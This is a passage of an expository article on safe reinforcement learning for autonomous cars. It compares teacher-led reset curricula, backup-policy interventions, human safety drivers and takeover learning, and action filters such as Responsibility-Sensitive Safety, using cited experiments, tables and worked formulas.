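An intervention that meets the learning-safety condition keeps the learner safe while it is in force. The teacher could use a single such intervention throughout training, but the order of interventions affects how good the final policy is.

In the version Turchetta and colleagues tested, the teacher moves on to the next intervention when the learner's average reward rises above one threshold and its rate of violations falls below another. A curriculum with K switches has K + 1 interventions and 2K thresholds, so there are 3K + 1 numbers to choose.

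The teacher chooses them by *Bayesian optimisation*. It trains a new learner under a candidate curriculum and measures the learner's final performance. A Gaussian process uses the results so far to predict how well other curricula would work. The teacher then tries the curriculum with the highest optimistic estimate (the prediction plus a multiple of its uncertainty) on another new learner, and repeats.

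Like SafeOpt, this search assumes smoothness, meaning that similar curricula should give similar results. But a wrong prediction here only leaves the learner badly taught, because the reset controllers still prevent crashes.

### Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander

*Frozen Lake* is a larger version of the grid above, with 10 × 10 cells and many lakes. The learner moves in its chosen direction 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Turchetta and colleagues gave the teacher three interventions. Two are soft resets, which return the learner to its previous cell when it comes within one or two cells of a lake and allow an average of 0.1 rescues per episode. The third is a hard reset, which sends the learner back to the start when it comes within one cell of a lake and allows no rescues.

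The teacher searched for a curriculum with up to two switches using 30 learners, 10 with random curricula and 20 with curricula selected using the Gaussian process. Ten new learners then trained with each curriculum in the comparison. The averages below come from three repetitions of the whole procedure.

| Training | Success afterwards | Failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |
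| Soft reset at one cell | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset at two cells | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0 |
| Earlier curriculum method | 57.4% | 0 |
| No teacher | 76.8% | 3,076 |

Learners trained with hard resets never reached the goal, because every mistake sent them back to the start. Those trained with soft resets found the goal but stopped improving, because mistakes had little consequence during training. The optimised curriculum uses soft resets until the learner knows where the goal is, then switches to hard resets. The earlier curriculum method did worse because it has to test the interventions from scratch on each learner.

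In *Lunar Lander*, the learner has to land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground. The ground changes in every episode, and the learner can't sense how high it is above the ground. There are two interventions, one using a narrow funnel above the pad and the other a wide one. Each intervention returns the learner to a safe position with zero speed if it leaves the funnel, or comes down too fast or too tilted over the pad.

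| Training | Final return | Success afterwards | Failures in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum | 233.8 | 88.4% | 1.6 |
| Narrow funnel | 183.0 | 72.4% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel | 210.6 | 81.4% | 3.4 |
| No teacher | 236.3 | 90.1% | 1,228.8 |

The narrow funnel makes learning fast, but the learner never experiences much of the space around the pad, so its performance levels off early. The wide funnel is closer to the real task, but learning in it is slower. The optimised curriculum starts with the narrow funnel. Learners trained this way performed almost as well as those trained without a teacher, with about 770 times fewer failures. The few remaining failures show that the funnels did not fully meet the learning-safety condition.

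Turchetta and colleagues then reused the curriculum for different learners. Learners with noisy position sensors succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time, against 85.5 per cent without a teacher, and failed 2.95 times in training instead of 1,651.9. Learners with one hidden layer in the network instead of two succeeded 92.2 per cent of the time, against 92.4 per cent without a teacher, and failed 2.2 times in training instead of 1,368.1. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure three times, success rates with the reused curricula were two or three percentage points lower than without a teacher, but the gap in training failures was just as large. The reset controller had accurate position data even when the learner's sensors were noisy. A test track could provide similar data through roadside sensors that detect more than the car's own.

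The table leaves out the failures that happened while the teacher searched for a curriculum. In Lunar Lander the teacher tried 14 curricula on 10 learners each. If those 140 learners failed between 1.0 and 3.4 times each, like the ones in the table, the search involved between 140 and 480 failures. The teacher also judged each learner by letting it fly without rescues at the end, and even learners from the best curriculum then failed 10.5 per cent of the time. The paper describes a safer evaluation that keeps one intervention on, but the experiments didn't use it. For physical machines, Turchetta and colleagues suggest finding the curriculum in simulation first.

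### What could rescue a car

Neither experiment involved a car, and in both the reset controller could do things that no car can. A car halfway across a junction can't go back to where it was two seconds ago, because another car may be there by now. It also can't stop instantly. Turchetta and colleagues themselves require that a reset be physically possible, and they assume, rather than prove, that the interventions are safe.

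Emergency braking is the obvious candidate for the teacher's intervention. At 50 km/h a car needs 12.1 metres to stop on dry asphalt, and if it makes ten decisions a second, it travels another 1.4 metres between decisions. The trigger states for a parked lorry ahead must therefore start about 13.5 metres away from it. On an otherwise empty road, the car then cannot reach an unsafe state without first entering a trigger state.

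A stopped car is safe only if everyone else can avoid it, and at a junction they may not be able to. Suppose the learner turns across the oncoming lane and the reset controller stops it there. An oncoming driver at 50 km/h who takes a second to react needs 26 metres to stop, and if the driver is closer than that, the rescue causes the crash. To prevent this, the rescue would have to begin before the car enters the junction, whenever somebody might arrive during the turn. The Zoox crashes described earlier show the same problem with traffic approaching from behind.

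A speed cap makes every rescue easier because it shortens the stopping distance. At 10 km/h, the limit in the lane-keeping experiment of Kendall and colleagues, that distance is about half a metre. But a speed cap alone intervenes only when the car exceeds the limit, so it would not stop the car from hitting a pedestrian at 9 km/h.

Only a closed track comes close to meeting the condition. Engineers decide who is on it, and they can leave wide run-off areas around it and add automatic braking and a speed cap. The track also fits CISR's assumption that the interventions won't be available after training, whereas automatic braking would normally stay on and filter the car's actions. However, a car that trains on an empty track doesn't learn to deal with traffic.

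Turchetta and colleagues defend their method by arguing that designing a rescue takes only approximate, local knowledge of how the world works. This is fair for the parked lorry, where the reset controller needs the distance, the speed and a low estimate of the tyres' grip, but not a map or the car's destination. At the junction, a rescue also requires knowing what several other people will do over the next few seconds, which is the hard part of driving.

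They also cite aircraft stall prevention and collision avoidance as systems that offer "near-absolute safety". But near-absolute safety still leaves a small chance of failure, which adds up over thousands of rescues. CISR moves the δ from the learner to the reset controller. This can be an improvement, because engineers can test a fixed controller repeatedly before any learner depends on it, while a learner's policy keeps changing.

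Such tests can also show how often a rescue fails. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, trained a controller to regain control of a skidding car. It first learned to race, including how to drift, and then practised recovering as quickly as possible. Over 294 skids, it performed 186.8 per cent better at recovery than a standard path-following controller. On a physical car at one-tenth scale, it recovered from one difficult skid half the time, while the standard controller always failed. Such a rescue is valuable in an emergency, but a learner can't rely on it while exploring.

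### Comparing the learner with a backup

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, object that CISR neither explains how to construct interventions nor guarantees that the learner ends up with a good policy. Their own algorithm, SAILR, derives the trigger states from a *backup policy* μ, such as braking to a stop. It estimates Q(s, a), the chance of an eventual failure if the learner takes action a and the backup policy is in control from then on. The backup takes over when

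Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

The left side is the extra risk of taking the learner's action instead of using the backup immediately. If the learner's action has a 5 per cent risk, the backup has a 2 per cent risk and η is 1 per cent, the backup takes over. If both risks are 60 per cent, the learner stays in control, because switching to the backup wouldn't reduce the risk. A rule based on total risk would intervene needlessly in that case.

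For the learner, the episode ends at the moment of the takeover with a reward of −1. SAILR therefore needs no cost limit and no Lagrange multiplier, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training. Wagener and colleagues prove that the finished policy, driving without the backup, satisfies

chance of failure ≤ Q(start, μ) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε

Here σ allows for errors in the risk estimate, ε is how far the learner falls short of the best policy for its modified task, and γ again discounts later steps. The backup has to be safe only from the starting state, a modest requirement. But the bound is sensitive to errors. With γ = 0.99, a combined σ + η of only 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to the permitted chance of failure.

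The proof also requires the rule to allow at least one action in every situation. Suppose a high-reward route leads to a situation where the rule blocks every action. The learner might take that route anyway, because the reward along the way outweighs the −1 at the end. It would then still take the route after the backup is removed, and crash.

Something like this probably happened in one experiment, where the learner, a simulated two-legged runner, had to keep part of its body within a certain range of heights. With a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next step, the runner never left the range in training, but it was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. A rule based on predictions several steps ahead produced policies that remained safe. A car's clean training record under supervision is therefore weak evidence of how it will drive without supervision.

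In the other task, a simulated robot earned reward for moving fast along a circle that lay partly outside the permitted area, and the backup braked it to a stop. In both tasks, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method. For one version of the robot's risk estimate, the researchers took ten million combinations of state and action, executed each action, let the backup take over and recorded the result. Nobody could collect such data on a road, because many of those trials end in the unsafe area.

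Wendl and colleagues found a gap in SAILR's performance guarantee. The guarantee depends on interventions becoming rarer over time, but Wagener and colleagues give no conditions that ensure this. SOOPER closes the gap, but it brings back the high-probability guarantee and the smoothness assumption that CISR was meant to avoid.

### Learning the rescue as well

If engineers can't write a good reset controller, the system might learn one. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one for the task and one for returning to the start. The return policy takes over early when its estimated chance of success falls too low. This greatly reduced how often a person had to reset the machine. It also produced a curriculum without a teacher, since the learner ventures further only as its ability to return improves. But a return policy that is still learning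 will sometimes fail, so the method reduces irreversible mistakes without ruling them out.

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first trained a safety policy in simulation, then kept it fixed while a second policy explored. They reject the assumption that a learner always has an emergency stop, because some states lead irreversibly to failure. Their two test systems, a pole balanced on a cart and a drone, fail if the controller does nothing, as does a moving car.

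### Small cars and simulated motorways

Researchers have used automatic rescues on physical cars, but only on small ones. Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, trained a one-tenth-scale racing car entirely on the track. The learner adds corrections to a conventional controller's commands. If the car leaves the track or turns too far from the direction of the racing line, the conventional controller alone steers it back, and a new episode begins. The permitted angle grows after each completed lap and shrinks each time the car leaves the track, so the rescue rule also serves as a curriculum. After 20 minutes of training, the car's lap times were up to 11.5 per cent shorter than those of the best conventional controller, at speeds above 6.5 metres per second.

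This is good evidence that an automatic rescue can keep a physical car learning without a person to reset it, but not that the car can learn without failures, because one of the two triggers for a rescue is the failure itself. An earlier system came closer to learning without failures. According to Hildisch and colleagues, its supervisor was designed to keep the car within states from which it could always avoid a crash, which amounts to the enclosing condition. That car learned within 10 minutes, but at no more than 2 metres per second.

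Other small cars crash during training and carry on. *FastRLAP* (2023) uses an automatic recovery policy after collisions. In *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026), the car drives on indoor courses bounded by flexible hoses, and a fixed controller backs it away from the barrier after each collision. Honda and colleagues argue that standard algorithms make the learner too cautious because they treat a collision as the end of all future reward, when the car will be driving again within seconds. ReBound penalizes the learner only for the impact and the lost time, and the car learns to drive faster. This is sensible as long as collisions damage neither the car nor the track, but on a road it would teach the car to accept collisions.

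The closest test to CISR in traffic is a simulation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, trained a learner to change lanes on a motorway under the supervision of a teacher that had learned to drive in a simpler setting. The cost depends on the gap to the nearest vehicle:

c = max(0, 1 − gap / (1.2 s × speed))

At 20 metres per second, the cost is zero if the gap is at least 24 metres, and 0.5 if it is 12 metres. Once the cost passes a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. The threshold rises when the teacher has recently driven less than a target share of the time, and falls when it has driven more. According to *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex* (2024), help is withdrawn in this way because a learner that relies too much on its teacher can't become much better than the teacher.

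After training, Huang and colleagues' learner crashed in 1 to 2 per cent of episodes, depending on how dense the traffic was, compared with 5 to 6 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian. In medium traffic, replacing the adjustable intervention threshold with a fixed setting raised the crash rate from 1 to 6 per cent. The learner also drove faster than its teacher, averaging 21.8 metres per second against 18.8. But when the surrounding cars' movements came from recordings of motorway traffic, it crashed in 9 per cent of episodes, against 15 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian.

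Huang and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee, and the design couldn't support one. The teacher reacts only after the gap has become too small, and it crashed in 1 per cent of episodes when it drove alone.

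## A safety driver as the safeguard

An automatic rescue covers only the dangers that engineers have described in advance. A safety driver can recognise others, such as a ball rolling out between parked cars, and can steer around a hazard as well as brake. Each takeover also provides a training signal that the car was doing something wrong. Both benefits depend on the driver noticing the danger in time.

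### Distance between takeovers as the reward

In a 2018 lane-keeping experiment by Kendall and colleagues at the British company Wayve, the safety driver was both the safeguard and the source of the reward. The car's total reward was the distance it drove before the driver stepped in. After 11 episodes at no more than 10 km/h, it could drive a 250-metre private road without a takeover.

The critic learned from takeovers through the update

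Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← rₜ₊₁ + 0.9 × (1 − dₜ) × Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁))

where Q is the estimated future reward and dₜ is 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 otherwise. Suppose the car earns 1 point per decision. If nobody ever takes over, the value of its present action is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or 10. If the driver takes over right after the action, the value is only 1. It is 6.5 if the takeover comes ten decisions later, and 9.6 if it comes thirty decisions later. A takeover therefore counts heavily against the last few decisions and hardly at all against earlier ones.

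This reward is enough for lane keeping, where the takeover comes soon after the steering error. The experiment left out traffic, junctions and normal road speeds. The car had no destination, and Kendall and colleagues warn that a car with this reward might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. They add that the training signal weakens as the car improves, because takeovers become rarer.

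Wayve soon broadened its approach. Its *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes a car that learned from 30 hours of human driving and then drove 35 km in tests on two urban routes it had not trained on. The company listed takeovers as one of several learning signals and concluded that a car needs to learn from both demonstrations and mistakes.

### A guardian that overrides the learner

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, model training on a driving lesson, with an instructor who lets the student drive and takes over in dangerous situations. Their method, EGPO, uses a *guardian*, which consists of an expert policy E and a rule for when the expert drives. Each step works as follows:

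1. The learner proposes an action a.
2. The guardian calculates E(a | s), the probability that the expert would choose this action in the same state.
3. If the probability is at least a threshold η, the car carries out the learner's action. Otherwise the expert chooses the action.
4. The algorithm stores the result. For steps where the expert drove, the update also lowers the estimated value of the learner's choices and raises that of the expert's.

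In a simplified case with three options, the expert might respond to a stopped car by braking with probability 0.9, swerving with probability 0.09 and accelerating with probability 0.01. With η = 0.05, the learner may brake or swerve but not accelerate.

As in CISR, the learner could exploit the help, so EGPO uses a Lagrangian method to limit the number of takeovers. When Peng and colleagues removed the limit, the learner headed straight for the edge of the road and failed every test. When they instead removed the reward, leaving takeovers as the only signal, the trained policy completed 79 per cent of its test routes, compared with 85 per cent for the full method.

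They also prove a limit on the expected number of failures during training, with later failures counting slightly less:

expected failures ≤ ε / (1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK / (1 − γ))

Here ε is the highest probability, in any state, that the expert's next action is unsafe, and K measures the range of actions that the guardian accepts. With ε = 10⁻⁶, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the limit is 0.012. The limit is proportional to ε, so it is ten times as high if the expert is ten times as likely to act unsafely. Weaker experts also led to more collisions during training in the experiments.

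In their main experiments, Peng and colleagues used an expert policy they had already trained, and the learner ended up performing about as well as this expert. Someone who already has such a policy has little need to train another, so a human guardian is the more useful case. They tested this on a single map in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Training took 15,000 steps, with a total safety penalty of 6.14, at one point per collision. A Lagrangian method without a guardian needed 185,000 steps to reach a similar success rate, with a penalty of 452.5.

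### Treating takeovers as a cost

The same group then built a method around the human guardian. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, put a person at a steering wheel and pedals connected to the simulator, and gave the learner no reward at all. Their method, HACO, trains the learner to prefer the person's actions to the ones the person overrode, to keep varying its actions wherever the person allows it, and to avoid takeovers. The learner pays for each takeover once, at its first step:

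C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (|a_n| |a_h|)

a_n is the learner's action and a_h the person's, each a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite.

This formula allows for slow human reactions. If the learner accelerates towards a queue of cars and then starts to brake just as the person takes over, a fixed penalty would punish the braking, which was correct. HACO's formula gives no penalty, because the learner and the person are both braking. When Li, Peng and Zhou tried a fixed penalty of 1, the learner ended up staying at its starting point. But HACO's formula does not account for how strong an action is, so a learner that brakes gently when the person brakes hard also receives no penalty.

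Training took about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. The table compares collisions during training, including those with traffic cones and warning triangles. All the figures come from the MetaDrive simulator.

| Training | Steps | Collisions | Per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO with a human guardian, one map | 15,000 | 6.14 | 0.4 |
| Lagrangian method, same map | 185,000 | 452.5 | 2.4 |
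| HACO, 50 training scenes | 30,000 | 30.14 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learner with a collision penalty, same scenes | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 |

HACO had about 90 times fewer collisions than the ordinary learner, mostly because it needed less training. Per step, it had only about 3 times fewer. It still had 30 collisions in 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, with a person watching the whole time. People may take less care when nobody can get hurt, but these figures aren't evidence that a human guardian prevents nearly every collision.

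The person, more than the algorithm, kept the number of training collisions low. With HG-DAgger, an older method that only imitates the person's corrections, the car had about 38 collisions in training, but its finished policy completed 4 per cent of the test routes, compared with 83 per cent for HACO's. Driving alone, HACO's policy averaged 0.79 collisions per route, against 0.16 for a human driver. It also tended to drive slowly and give way too often, which Li, Peng and Zhou attribute to people usually intervening by slowing the car down.

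### From the simulator to a campus

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using a related method, H-DSAC, to train a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. The algorithm again receives no reward. At each takeover it assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action the person overrode. Further updates carry these values back to earlier moments, so an action that tends to lead to takeovers gets a low value even if nobody overrode it.

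At first the vehicle acted randomly, and the safety driver often had to take over. Between 10,000 and 40,000 steps it learned to drive straight, though its speed still fluctuated. At around 50,000 steps Li, Wang and colleagues introduced more complex situations with pedestrians, cyclists and traffic, and takeovers rose sharply. They fell again by 60,000 steps. By about 80,000 steps, or 2.2 hours of driving at ten decisions a second, the vehicle could complete the route without help. On a second route it had not trained on, it steered around an obstacle and got through a busy junction.

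This goes well beyond the empty road of 2018, and it is the best evidence here that a person can supervise a learning car around other road users. But 2.2 hours is too short to tell us much about rare accidents. Even if nothing went wrong in that time, the rule of three would only exclude accident rates above about 1.4 an hour. The collision counts come from separate runs in the MetaDrive simulator, where H-DSAC had 32 collisions in 50,000 steps, not many more than the 23 that its human supervisors had when they drove the same number of steps themselves.

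### How far the car travels before a person reacts

EGPO's guardian checks an action before the car carries it out, but a safety driver sees only what the car is already doing and then needs time to react. The next table assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s².

| Speed | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 4.2 m | 0.5 m | 4.6 m |
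| 30 km/h | 12.5 m | 4.3 m | 16.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 12.1 m | 32.9 m |

At 50 km/h, the car travels about 21 metres before the safety driver reacts. The automatic rescue in the previous section checks for danger ten times a second, so the car travels only 1.4 metres between checks.

Steering errors leave even less time. Suppose an exploring car turns 5 degrees away from the direction of its lane. In 1.5 seconds it drifts 0.36 metres sideways at 10 km/h and 1.8 metres at 50 km/h. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so at 50 km/h it would be almost a metre into the next lane before the driver touched the wheel. Random steering was tolerable in Kendall and colleagues' experiment largely because the car was slow.

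Takeover experiments often give drivers a warning. In *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance*, a voice asked the driver to take control about 7 seconds ahead, which is 97 metres at 50 km/h. The safety driver of an exploring car usually gets no such warning, because exploration involves trying actions whose outcomes the software can't yet predict.

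### Attention falls as the car improves

A driver also has to be paying attention to react in 1.5 seconds. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes partial automation as turning the driver from an operator into a supervisor, and people are poor at supervising something that rarely goes wrong. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated how well radar operators noticed infrequent signals. They call the decline in detection over time the *vigilance decrement*.

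According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes of a task, and performance then levels off. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the events to detect are rare. Supervising a good self-driving car meets both conditions. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* explains that people in this state are prone to drowsiness and distraction, and that a driver may turn to some other activity. The operator in the Tempe crash, for example, was streaming a television show.

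The effect on safety can be large even if the decline looks modest. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15 per cent drop in detection within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Suppose a fresh safety driver catches 99 of every 100 dangerous errors. After a 15 per cent drop, the driver catches 84 and misses 16 instead of 1. The crash rate is

dangerous errors per mile × share of errors that the driver misses

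so the car would have to make 16 times fewer dangerous errors just to keep the crash rate the same. The 15 per cent is not a measurement of safety drivers, and the real figure could be better or worse. But the two factors do pull against each other, because a car that makes fewer errors gives its supervisor less to do.

Even a safety driver who never tires is not enough for a car that has just begun to learn. If the driver misses 1 error in 100, the car matches the human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles only if it makes a dangerous error no more than once in 5,000 miles. Kendall and colleagues' car ended an episode every 18 metres during training. Most of the errors that ended episodes would have been harmless even without a takeover, but 18 metres is still far short of 5,000 miles.

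### What a late takeover teaches

Late takeovers also produce misleading training data. Suppose a car has to turn right at a junction but stays in the left lane. The safety driver waits for it to change lanes, then takes over 30 metres before the junction and cuts across. The recording shows where the car failed but contains no example of the right action, which was to change lanes 100 metres earlier. A car trained to imitate the recording learns to cut across at the last moment.

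*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 11,162 takeovers from supervised cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars drove with a fixed policy and training took place afterwards, so they were not exploring. Some takeovers came too late, and others were unnecessary because the car's plan had been reasonable.

For the six seconds before each takeover, the method searches for a better plan than the recorded one. It moves the driver's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, in half-second steps. It also takes the 32 plans that the car's policy generates and makes three random variations of each. A separate network, trained on ordinary driving and on the takeovers, scores all the candidates. If the best candidate scores clearly higher than the recording, it replaces the recording as the training example, which happened about a third of the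 time.

Ren and colleagues tested the resulting policies in 587 difficult situations reconstructed from other takeover recordings. The table gives the percentage of situations each policy completed successfully.

| Situation | Original policy | Imitating takeovers | Improved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.9 | 84.9 | 92.7 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4 | 79.0 | 82.5 |
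| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8 | 38.8 | 51.0 |
| Junction | 67.7 | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6 | 63.8 | 72.3 |
| All | 70.9 | 75.3 | 81.6 |

Plain imitation helped overall but made the car slightly worse in two of the five situations. With only the half-second time shift, the success rate was about 75 per cent. Adding shifts of 1 and 1.5 seconds raised it to 76, and also adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81. This suggests that many corrections came at least two seconds too late. However, nobody knows what would have happened if the driver had acted earlier. Some of the shifted paths left the road, and the other vehicles in the tests followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

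*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language to fill the same gap. Its system, TakeVLA, starts from a model that describes in a sentence what it is about to do, then plans a path to match. The model learns from the expert's driving during a takeover. There is no expert driving to copy for the second before the takeover, so the model learns a sentence that fits the coming danger, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. It then practises in reconstructions of the takeover scenes, trying several responses and learning from their scores.

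After three rounds, the share of test routes the car completed without a violation rose from 64.8 to 73.7 per cent. The average time to collision, which is the time until the car would hit a road user ahead if neither changed speed, rose by 11.76 per cent. In the first round, adding the expert's driving raised this time from 7.23 to 7.56 seconds, and adding the sentences for the preceding second raised it from 7.53 to 7.99. So the car learned at least as much about keeping its distance from the moments before the takeover as from the takeover itself. But these results come from the simulator CARLA, and the expert was a program with access to the exact position of everything in the scene. It took over, for example, when it predicted a collision within one second, which would often be too late for a human expert.

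Drivers also differ in when and how they intervene. When Li, Peng and Zhou asked people to take over less often but for longer at a time, the trained policy's success rate fell from 83 to 40 per cent, though they ran this variation only once. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* reports that a driver's behaviour also keeps changing during a single takeover, so a correction may include a few seconds of unsteady driving.

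*Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports more encouraging results. In its experiments, the human guides needed only common sense, and the policy improved even if their actions were undesirable. A learner can average out clumsy corrections over many episodes, but this tolerance for poor guidance doesn't help prevent crashes, because a collision can't be undone.

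### Letting the car ask for help

If people can't watch continuously, the car could call them when it needs them. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, present a method called SAGE that does this with two signals, which they name fear and curiosity. A set of learned models predicts what will follow from the car's next action. Fear combines the predicted chance c of a safety violation with the models' uncertainty σ:

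F = β × c + (1 − β) × σ

where β sets the weight of each part. Curiosity measures how wrong the latest prediction turned out to be, and it lowers the threshold τ at which the expert takes over:

τ = τ_max − ρ × (τ_max − τ_min)

Here ρ is the curiosity signal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose c = 0.3, σ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, so fear is 0.35, and the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.6. On a familiar road with ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.56, which is above the fear value, so the car keeps driving. On an unfamiliar road with ρ = 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.28, which is below the fear value, so the expert takes over.

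In simulated traffic based on Waymo recordings, where other vehicles were deliberately made dangerous, the finished policy crashed in 13.2 per cent of test scenes, compared with 43.8 per cent for an ordinary learner. In physical tests, a small indoor robot moving at roughly 0.4 metres per second reached its goal in all 80 trials.

The expert in the Waymo scenes was another trained policy, which could take control instantly. A person who has been reading needs several seconds to understand the situation, so the car would have to request help much earlier, when the danger is harder to predict. Hu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the fear signal can come too late or without good reason, particularly when sensors fail or the situation is very unusual. An exploring car also needs help most when it fails to detect its own errors.

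In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robotics project, a second learned system decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to hand back control, while a person remains as a backup. This relieves the person of routine corrections, but it probably also means they intervene less often, and people become less vigilant when they rarely have to intervene.

### Making the safety driver more reliable

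Test programmes can reduce these weaknesses without giving up human supervision. A camera can detect when the driver is looking at a phone and trigger an alarm. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* explores spoken and visual messages as a remedy for monotony. Such measures would probably have caught the operator in Tempe, but they work less well on a driver who is watching the road while thinking about something else.

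Shorter shifts also help. Li, Peng and Zhou limited sessions to about an hour, followed by at least three hours of rest. But an hour is still long if most of the decline in vigilance comes within the first 15 minutes.

A second operator should help more. If each of two people misses 16 per cent of dangerous errors and their lapses are independent, both miss the same error only 2.6 per cent of the time. But they sit through the same uneventful drive, so their attention is likely to lapse at the same time. If only one of them has pedals, the other has to warn that person, which delays the response. Neither can do much about a car that brakes hard for no reason, which causes many test-driver injuries.

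Low speed is the most dependable of these measures because it works even when the driver reacts slowly. At 10 km/h, the car stops within 5 metres of the point where the danger appears, and a collision at that speed is rarely fatal. But the car can't learn manoeuvres that require higher speeds, such as merging onto a motorway.

A closed track suits the early stages of training, when the car makes the most mistakes. The car must eventually drive in real traffic, and the campus vehicle's takeovers rose sharply when it did. A safety driver who has just spent weeks watching the car perform well on a track would need to be most alert on the first day outside it.

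## Filters that check each action before the car takes it

An *action filter*, also called a shield, is software that checks each action before the car carries it out and substitutes a safer one if the check fails. A safety driver can only react to what the car is already doing. Unlike the reset controllers described earlier, an action filter normally stays on after training.

### Learned wishes and fixed constraints

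Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued for a design of this kind in 2016. Because rare accidents make the total reward too erratic to learn from, they took safety out of the learning altogether and split the policy into two functions:

path = T(D(state))

D, the learned part, sets the car's goals, called *Desires*. T, a planning program written by engineers, searches for the path that best fits the Desires without breaking fixed safety rules.

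Their example is a double merge, where two streams of traffic run together for about 100 metres and many cars have to cross to the other side. The Desires are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby car: give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep clear of it. The planner turns these into penalties. If the label is "give way", the car should arrive at least 0.5 seconds after the other car at the point where their paths cross. A path that gets the car there only 0.2 seconds after the other car receives a penalty of 0.3.

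The planner also discards any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another car is predicted to be at nearly the same time. No choice of Desires can make the planner accept a forbidden path, so the learner can experiment freely with when to push in and when to wait. A badly trained D can still make the car hesitate or miss its exit.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained D by imitation and then by ten rounds of practice in a simulator, with half the cars learning and the other half keeping fixed policies. They published videos but no numerical results, and called the result a demonstration. The planner also looked only one second ahead. A car at 16 m/s, the speed in their example, needs two seconds to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², so a path can be clear for one second and still lead to a crash that is by then unavoidable.

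### A safe following distance

A year later, the same three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed rules that account for what could happen until the car comes to a complete stop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a model that formalizes five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

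For the first rule, they calculate how much space a car needs if the car in front suddenly brakes:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout the response time and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s².

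| | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during the response time | 10.4 m | 21.5 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 57.8 m | 66.1 m |
| Less the front car's braking distance | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Safe distance | 43.2 m | 62.6 m |

An extra half second of response time costs 19 metres, partly because the car may be accelerating during it.

As a filter, the rule lets the learner choose any acceleration up to 3 m/s² while the gap is longer than the safe distance. Once the gap becomes too short, the car has ρ seconds to respond. It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A proof by induction shows that the rear car never hits the front one. The car starts in a safe situation, and the formula leaves enough room to respond whenever the situation becomes dangerous, so no collision can happen before the situation is safe again.

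When several cars are nearby, the filter calculates the highest permitted acceleration for each one and uses the lowest as the limit. This works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

### Computing everywhere the others could be

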